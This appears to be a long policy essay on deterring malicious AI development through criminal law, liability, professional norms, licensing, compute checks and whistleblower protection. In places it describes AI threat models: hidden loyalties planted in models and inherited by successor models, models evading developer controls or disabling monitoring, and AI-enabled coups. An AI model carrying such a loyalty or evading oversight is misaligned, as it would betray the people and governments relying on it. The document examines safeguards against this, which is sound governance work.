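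The two laws also differ in what prosecutors must prove. The Atomic Energy Act requires knowledge, while the bill would accept recklessness, so the bill could convict more people, though it threatens a shorter sentence. The Act also defines an atomic weapon partly by purpose, as a device whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one, so the builder's motive is irrelevant if the device is a bomb. A power reactor can also cause a disaster, but it is legal to build and operate one with a licence. Most general-purpose models resemble the reactor more than the bomb, because people build them mainly for harmless work.

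### Two narrower proposals

The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that pose serious threats, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute is concerned about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control. It names Hamza Chaudhry as the author but gives no congressional sponsor or bill number, so the act appears to be model legislation rather than a bill before Congress.

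The AI company Anthropic has drafted a bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would test the models and would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on their results. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

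Under an AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Neely, a governance consultant, credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but warns that companies drafting their own rules tend to set standards they can meet. The full draft was still unpublished in late October.

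Anthropic says the draft represents the policy framework it published in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the framework's penalties as civil fines that are tied to worldwide revenue and would rise with repeated violations. The framework covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

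CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all current US bills on advanced AI define a catastrophe by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. Hardly any malicious AI built so far would meet these thresholds. An abuse-image generator can harm thousands of children without killing anyone, and nobody has shown that a chatbot like WormGPT caused losses anywhere near $1 billion. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft could also exclude a hidden loyalty that stays inactive for years until its builder sends a signal.

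### Convicting a company

In a large company, perhaps no single employee knows enough to be guilty. One engineer may know that a model can switch off its monitoring, while another knows that the company will release it on Monday. Corporate criminal liability allows prosecutors to charge the company itself.

In American federal courts, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this principle in 1909, in a case about illegal railway rebates. The company can be guilty even if the employee is junior and managers had told him not to do it. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court went further and allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew.

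British law is narrower, because the employee usually has to be senior. But under the Bribery Act 2010, a company also commits a crime if someone working for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Legislators could create a similar offence for AI developers. A company whose engineer built a hidden loyalty into an AI system for its benefit would then have to prove that it had proper controls. If the engineer acted only for himself, the company would probably be a victim, so the offence would need broader wording to cover that case.

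One argument for dissolving companies is that a fine may not deter a rich one. American courts can generally fine a company up to twice what it gained from a federal crime, or twice what its victims lost. A fine of twice the gain makes the crime unprofitable on average only if the chance of conviction is above one half. If a company expects to earn $10 billion from an illegal release and thinks it has a 20% chance of being convicted, its expected fine on this basis is $4 billion, leaving an expected profit of $6 billion.

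Real penalties can be small in the same way. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion civil penalty on Facebook for privacy violations, then a record. The company's revenue the year before was about $56 billion, and its share price rose when news of the settlement broke. Shareholders also bear the fines, and the executives who took the risk may already have left with their bonuses.

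Dissolution would be much harder to treat as a cost of business, but courts and prosecutors may hesitate to use it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002 with obstructing justice, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had nothing to do with the offence. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later, too late to save it. Executives may not take the threat seriously if they doubt that the government would close a company with millions of customers. Closing a company also does not get rid of its model, which creditors might want to sell, so the bill's provision for supervised destruction matters as much as the penalty.

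### Civil liability and punitive damages

Victims can also sue. In an ordinary negligence case, they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury, but they don't have to show a bad motive. If they win, the court awards compensatory damages, which aim to put them in the position they would have been in without the injury.

Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish the defendant and deter others, so courts normally require something worse than carelessness. In California, for instance, the victim has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

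A victim of AI built to cause harm could often prove malice, but the builder may be anonymous or unable to pay. Large developers can pay, but their victims would have to prove that the company consciously disregarded a danger, and a company that ran some safety tests can dispute that.

A catastrophe creates a different difficulty, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is

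0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected cost is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

A $100 million safeguard that removes the risk would be well worth the money to society, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. Punitive damages do not change this, because compensatory damages alone would exceed everything the developer owns. A catastrophe that kills enough people or brings down the courts may also leave nobody able to sue.

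In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts address this by awarding punitive damages, without requiring malice or recklessness, when a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose the same model also has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident. The catastrophe would leave $950 billion unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is 0.001 × $950 billion = $950 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to award $950 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.5 billion after each small accident. The developer could pay that, and the $100 million safeguard would now be well worth buying.

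The main obstacle is that $9.5 billion is 95 times the compensatory damages, far above the limit the Supreme Court suggested. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first, particularly if someone plans them in secret.

### Whether the line is clear enough

A criminal law must define what it prohibits. The smallpox statute covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and derivatives that share more than 85% of its gene sequence, which a laboratory can check. No comparable test exists for superintelligence. Outperforming humans in "most domains" could mean beating the average adult or the best specialist, and there is no agreed list of domains.

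The sponsors' wording changed within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. A model that equals a good lawyer, doctor and programmer might therefore have been illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the bill's, at least under this part of the definition.

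The precursor traits are even harder to defend. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. Deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence requires a similar guess about machines that do not exist yet. However, the Court also said that juries can generally apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. The listed traits are easier to test for, so a narrower bill could keep the list and drop the general phrase.

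Reason objects that the list already covers existing models. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current systems can automate research to build smarter AI and can bypass restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Read literally, the bill might even cover a student who keeps an open-weight model on a laptop, if the model can deceive people. Prosecutors would still have to prove at least recklessness, but the student should not have to rely on that. Casar responds to the charge of overreach by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. His response addresses objections to the pause, which has a numerical threshold, better than objections to the list of traits.

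The threshold of 10^25 operations is clear enough for a court to apply, because a developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed it. But it measures the size of the training run, which is only loosely related to danger. A small model trained on virology data could be more useful to someone planning a biological attack than a large one trained on novels. A threshold that catches only the most capable systems today may also catch ordinary ones as computing power becomes cheaper.

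### Malicious builders or careless firms

If one AI chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would need roughly 290,000 days to reach the same threshold of 10^25 operations. A company with 10,000 chips could finish in about 29 days, while a forum seller with ten chips would need almost 80 years. The bill's pause would therefore mainly force large firms to change their plans, and these firms may be reckless but rarely want to hurt anyone.

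Firms like these are also the easiest to deter. They have offices, named directors, lawyers who read new statutes, and a great deal to lose. An additional offence does little to deter a criminal who already risks prison for fraud or abuse imagery, unless it makes him easier to convict. It does even less to deter a foreign government's engineers, who have little to fear from an American court.

Restricting firms that have no malicious intent can still hinder malicious people, because it limits what they can steal or adapt. This is deterrence by denial, and it works only for capabilities that nobody has released yet. The bill cannot recall the open-weight models that criminals already have, and a foreign developer could release stronger ones.

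Sanders accepts that the United States cannot prevent superintelligence alone, and compares the task with Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. Some critics, including people in the technology industry, say that a mandatory American pause should wait for an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

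The sponsors reply that companies have already had a chance to restrain themselves. In their press release, they point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to pause or halt work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and they accuse all three of racing ahead anyway. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

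## Professional norms and refusal by developers

An engineer can refuse to build a harmful system years before a legislature defines it. For example, a programmer whose manager asks for a model with a hidden loyalty can refuse immediately, without having to prove anyone's intent to a jury. Norms also spread across borders more easily than statutes, because researchers in Shenzhen and Boston submit to the same journals and compete for the same prizes.

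Capable systems usually take several skilled people to build, and any of them can object or tell an outsider. Suppose each member of a team has a 5% chance of exposing a harmful project, independently of the others. For a team of n people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^n

which is about 14% for a team of three and 64% for a team of twenty. Refusing to take part is a weaker obstacle than exposure, since the manager can look for somebody else.

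It is optimistic to assume that developers act independently, because people take cues from their colleagues, and anyone planning something shameful will choose a team they expect to keep quiet. Developers who speak out may also lose their jobs unless the law protects them. Teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the programming, leaving fewer people who could object.

### How a norm reaches a builder

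The inequality for deterrence, p · C + R + D > q · B, has no term for conscience, which acts like a penalty that the builder suffers even if nobody ever finds out. But conscience may be weakest in the people whom others most want to stop.

Reputation, the R in the inequality, matters only if somebody finds out what the builder did and the builder cares what they think. A professor usually cares a good deal what other professors think, but a forum seller who trades under a false name can drop the name and start again.

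Employers can turn a bad reputation into a loss of income by refusing to hire people who have worked on malicious AI. Engineers can also refuse to work for employers who develop it. If enough good engineers refuse to join a project, it has to pay more for worse ones, which adds to D, the difficulty of the work.

Journals and conferences decide which research earns credit, so they can reject a harmful paper or ask its authors to leave out the details a criminal would need. Funders can act earlier by refusing to support the research, as the US National Institutes of Health did in April 2015 when it announced that it would not fund gene editing in human embryos. Neither editors nor funders have leverage over developers who have their own money and do not want to publish.

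### Recommendations and codes of ethics

The best-known attempt to give AI researchers such norms came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) recommended that researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let worries about misuse influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. They also wanted AI researchers to borrow practices from fields with longer experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. They suggested exploring ideas such as risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern.

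OpenAI tried something like this a year later. In February 2019 it announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. Two researchers from Brown University released a replica that August, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI published the full model in November. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the delay mattered little, but one laboratory's restraint had kept a model of that kind from the public for only about six months.

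Professional associations have used codes of ethics partly to convince the public that they can regulate themselves, as Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, a set of notes for a software engineering course. They thought a code backed by an ethics review board would deter misconduct. This works reasonably well in medicine, where a doctor who loses his licence cannot practise. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which adopted its first code in 1972 and revised it in 2018, can expel members, but they can go on programming because programmers generally need no licence.

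A code might still influence people who read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each of 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions developers had posted online, participants then chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

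Seeing the code of ethics made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One decision, which resembled Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, was whether to write software that evades a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code agreed to write it (43%), as did 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

The experiment has some weaknesses. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a large effect, by a rough calculation about 27 percentage points on a choice that 40% of people make. The comparison group had also just read that ethics was central to the company, so the code was compared with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Participants also faced no consequences for their answers. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields in which people with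 a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no effect, including the one they used as a model for their own.

Knowing about a scandal seemed to influence students more than reading the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = .013). However, students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

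Microsoft has since drafted a code that applies to models instead of engineers. It published the 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. The draft is about keeping humans in control, and Microsoft intends to use it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It would bar the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

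Such rules could make it harder to build a hidden loyalty into a model inside Microsoft, since hiding one is difficult when the model reveals its reasoning. An engineer whose manager asks him to break a published rule can also cite that rule when refusing. But Microsoft can change the rules at any time.

### Pledges, boycotts and petitions

Some developers have gone further and named things they will not build. In July 2018 more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without human control. In April 2024 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data, a commitment more directly relevant to malicious AI. Neither pledge included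 a penalty for breaking it.

Researchers can penalise an institution by boycotting it. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries said they would stop working with KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. The threat worked because a university needs visitors and collaborators, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the promise changed any research.

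The best-known refusal by employees took place at Google the same spring. The company was working on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

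Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had also worked on the 2018 report on malicious use, published a survey of such activism in 2020. He attributed its successes to AI workers' coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power they had because they were in short supply. Both can fade, and even then employees did not always win. In 2019 Microsoft kept a contract worth about $480 million to supply headsets to the US Army, despite a protest letter from staff. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

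AI workers are also less united than the petitions suggest. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to military logistics. In a survey of 160 American AI professionals published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, only about a quarter felt negative about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Developers would probably be much more united against an abuse-image generator. Their opposition has rarely been needed to stop a company, because few companies with staff who might protest want to build one.

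### The gene-edited babies

Biologists' norm against making gene-edited babies was much clearer than most norms among programmers, but He Jiankui broke it. He was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and another had a third edited child in 2019.

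He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies went against written norms. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington had declared that it would be irresponsible to make such children before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade the use of genetically altered embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui had even drafted ethical principles, which *The CRISPR Journal* published in the week the news broke and later retracted because he had not disclosed his clinical work.

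Besides his own team, several American scientists knew beforehand because He had confided in them. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018, replied that he disapproved and asked not to be told more. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University had told He that the plan was reckless. Neither man went public. Scientists normally keep each other's unpublished work confidential, and there was no obvious authority for an American to tell about an experiment in China. The experiment became public in November 2018 because the journalist Antonio Regalado came across the trial in a Chinese register.

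More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work within a day or so after it became public, and the university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that all three had forged ethical approval documents. In 2021 China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime in its own right, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

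The practice did not spread. Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. By the end of 2025 nobody had confirmed another such birth. The threat of prison may have deterred others as much as the anger of colleagues did, and the two effects are hard to separate because the anger helped bring about the new law. The restraint may be temporary, since by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing, and one of them, Preventive, reported raising about $30 million.

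For AI, the most worrying part of He Jiankui's case is that several of his confidants objected, but only to him. If a team trained a hidden loyalty into a model, everyone who disapproved could likewise leave quietly. He Jiankui also needed embryologists, a clinic and willing couples, any of whom might have stopped him, whereas a programmer adapting an open-weight model may not need anyone else.

### Commitments under pressure

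In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Its promise on weapons had lasted less than seven years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI, in which they thought democracies should be ahead. The change is a clear example of competitive pressure, since a promise that a company makes alone costs it more revenue as rivals win the contracts it has turned down.

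Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic did not drop these limits, and the US government penalised it.

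The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two legal grounds, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

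On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that its ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

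In the government's view, the disputed uses would not count as malicious AI, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful ones. The dispute is about whether a developer may hold a customer to a stricter standard than the law does. Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how an army fights. Defenders of Anthropic can reply that a supplier is free to refuse work, and that a norm against mass surveillance matters most when the customer is powerful enough to carry it out.

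Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the Washington majority, thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. This fear bears closely on hidden loyalties, because a military buyer may see little difference between a model designed to refuse some tasks on ethical grounds and one that secretly obeys its manufacturer. Developers who want to build limits into their products could partly address this fear by writing the limits down and letting the customer test for any others.

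### Removing hacking skills from a model

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot chose to limit the hacking skills of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models can do, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) explains that the company also removed such material from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success.

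Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test in which models exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July, so criminals still received a much better hacking tool.

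The earlier model, Kimi K3, already helped with exploits and offensive cyber operations without refusing when British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Removing knowledge in training has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user who strips out the refusals still has to find suitable data and retrain the model to restore the knowledge.

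Because of its restraint, Moonshot scored lower than DeepSeek on its own test and may have lost some customers who wanted the model for legitimate security work. The model seems to have lost little ability in ordinary programming. Constantin reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

Moonshot may have acted partly because it expected regulation, and not only out of conscience. The week before, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, according to InternetUA, and Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington.

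DeepSeek's stronger model is also open, so a criminal who finds Kimi inadequate can download that instead. Similarly, when Stability AI filtered sexual images much more strictly from the training data of its image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, many users stayed with version 1.5, which they already had. A developer's restraint therefore protects the public most when nobody else has released an equally good model, which is also when the developer gives up the most by holding back.

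### Builders outside the profession

People who sell criminal chatbots do not belong to the ACM, apply for jobs at Google or submit papers to conferences, so expulsion, rejection and the contempt of engineers mean little to them. Professional norms can hardly change their intentions, but can still affect which models are available to them, since they usually adapt models that professionals built.

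Criminals also have norms, though mostly to protect themselves. In May 2021, after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast, the administrators of two large Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements for ransomware because it was attracting too much attention. Forum administrators could ban malicious AI for the same reason if it drew the police to them. But someone who tunes an image model alone for his own use does not need a forum and has no colleagues who could refuse to help him.

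## Institutions that make malicious development harder to carry out or hide

An engineer who wants to give his company's model a hidden loyalty usually needs time on the company's chips, access to its training data, and colleagues who do not ask what the extra data is for. Institutions can be designed so that each of these needs gives someone a chance to notice or object. Banks similarly require two signatures on a large payment, which hinders a dishonest clerk even if nobody knows which clerk is dishonest.

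This is deterrence by denial, though a check that leaves a record can also raise the chance of punishment. Denial works even on people who do not fear prison, as long as they need something a gatekeeper controls.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose a malicious project has to pass three checks, each with a 30% chance of catching it. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing all three is 0.7^3, or about 34%. But if all three rely on the same false document, a project that passes one will probably pass the others, and its chance of passing all three stays near 70%.

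| Mechanism | Who acts | What they see | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Experts at a university, funder or company | The research proposal | Before building |
| Licence | A government agency | Plans, security measures, test results | Before training or release |
| Identity check | A seller of computing power | Who the customer is and how much he uses | During building, or while the system runs |
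| Whistleblower protection | An employee | Whatever his job shows him | Any stage |
| Checks inside a developer | Colleagues and outside auditors | Training data, changes to the model, the finished model | During building and before deployment |

### Review boards

Yampolskiy proposed that a board of AI experts decide whether each research proposal concerns ordinary AI or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to solve problems of every kind. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought such a board was very unlikely to prevent the creation of an uncontrolled AGI, but would at least slow it down. The board would also have to ask what each system is for, because otherwise it would approve most malicious AI, such as abuse-image generators, which are technically ordinary.

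Biologists have had review boards for about half a century. American institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health for genetic engineering need a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them with no other tie to the institution. The committee must approve the plans for many experiments before work starts. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs must register with the government, and the FBI checks the backgrounds of staff who handle them.

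Reviewers have much more influence over an experiment before it is done, but biologists have sometimes had the hardest arguments afterwards. By 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, had made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board then asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published in full.

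Boards that oversee biology research have power because researchers need things such as grants and the legal right to hold certain germs. Companies do much of the leading AI research with their own money and need neither. Tying funding to review has worked better at universities. Since 2020, Stanford University has required AI researchers applying for certain grants to describe their project's risks to society, and a panel can ask for changes before they receive the money. After a first trial with 41 proposals, 58% of the applicants surveyed said the process had influenced the design of their project.

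These applicants were willing to think about risks. A malicious applicant would describe a harmless project, or forge the approval as He Jiankui's team did. A colleague who later sees the real work can still compare it with the false application the board approved, and a prosecutor can use the difference as evidence of intent.

### Licences for the most capable systems

A licensing requirement is stronger than a review because working without a licence can be an offence. Prosecutors would only have to show that the builder had no licence, which is much easier than proving malice. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes proposals to require government approval, as in aerospace and nuclear energy, for any training run above a set amount of computing. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would refuse to start a large run without that approval. The Sanders bill's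 charters would work similarly.

The licensing agency would depend heavily on what applicants told it. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived American regulators about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, a model whose two crashes had killed 346 people. Nobody at Boeing wanted a crash, so someone planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system would have even more reason to lie. An AI licence would therefore offer little protection unless inspectors could examine the training data and run their own tests.

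Licensing also tends to favour large firms that can afford the paperwork. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that spreading AI development across more actors can make enforcement harder. An agency can inspect ten developers more thoroughly than a thousand, but if everyone relies on ten models, a hidden loyalty in one of them is worth far more to whoever planted it.

### Checks on buyers of computing power

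Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the cloud computing infrastructure that most AI developers use. Governments could require them to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. In January 2021 President Trump ordered such checks on foreign customers, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report AI training. In 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that cloud companies and their customers report on the development of the most advanced models, including the results of safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

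Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. As Curl and Rozenshtein note, regulators could use these measurements with little extra work, and the largest cloud companies are all American. But a cloud company mostly sees a customer's name, payments and amount of computing used. It does not normally see what the customer is training or why, and honest customers would object if it looked.

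Quantity reveals little about people who adapt existing models. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Adapting a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

A computing job of about 5 × 10^17 operations would take 20 minutes on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The job is about 20 million times smaller than the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders bill's pause would begin. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover students' coursework.

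Identity checks are therefore useful mainly against someone training a large model from scratch, such as a front company for a foreign government. They might also hinder the seller of a criminal chatbot when he rents servers to run it, though he could look for a less careful host. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly warn that in markets that are easy to enter, rules that bind only established firms may push business towards less scrupulous ones.

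### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees see things that outside inspectors can't, but they may lose their jobs for reporting them. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released them from the promise.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some employees of AI developers since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They may not punish covered employees, or use contracts to silence them, for reporting either of two things:

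- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk;
- a violation of the act itself.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that his report is true. He can take it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that his report contributed to his punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated him the same way without the report.

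SB 53's whistleblower protections have two gaps that matter for malicious AI. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices strange training data may not be protected. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but it is unclear which law someone would break by building a hidden loyalty into an AI system.

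In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that would protect people in every state who report AI security vulnerabilities or "AI violations". These violations include failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, which could cover a hidden loyalty even if no other law forbids one. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*, employees could take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay.

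Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, have backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In early June 2026 the bill was still in the committee that received it on the day it was introduced. Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it has not passed.

Whistleblower protection can make a large difference in a large team, but it does not help when a developer works alone and has no colleagues to report the project. If protection raised each member's chance of exposing a harmful project from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one person speaks up would rise from 64% to 88% in a team of twenty, but only from 14% to 27% in a team of three.

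### Guarding against a hidden loyalty

Anyone who wants to seize power normally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. They warn that the head of an AI company, or a few of its staff, might build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army or government later uses. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, one generation could pass the loyalty to the next.

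One remedy is to share authority over training so that nobody can alter a model alone. A second person, preferably from another team, reviews each change to the training data or code before it takes effect. The strength of this safeguard depends heavily on who chooses the reviewer. Suppose ten people can approve changes and one of them is a malicious developer's accomplice. If the developer picks his own reviewer, he can get approval every time. If the company assigns reviewers at random, he has a one-in-ten chance of getting his accomplice, and otherwise has to show the change to someone honest.

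Shared authority is weaker against the chief executive, who can dismiss or promote the people who share it. This is a good reason to bring in independent auditors to examine the training data and the model before deployment. These auditors need a contract or a law that the chief executive cannot quietly set aside.

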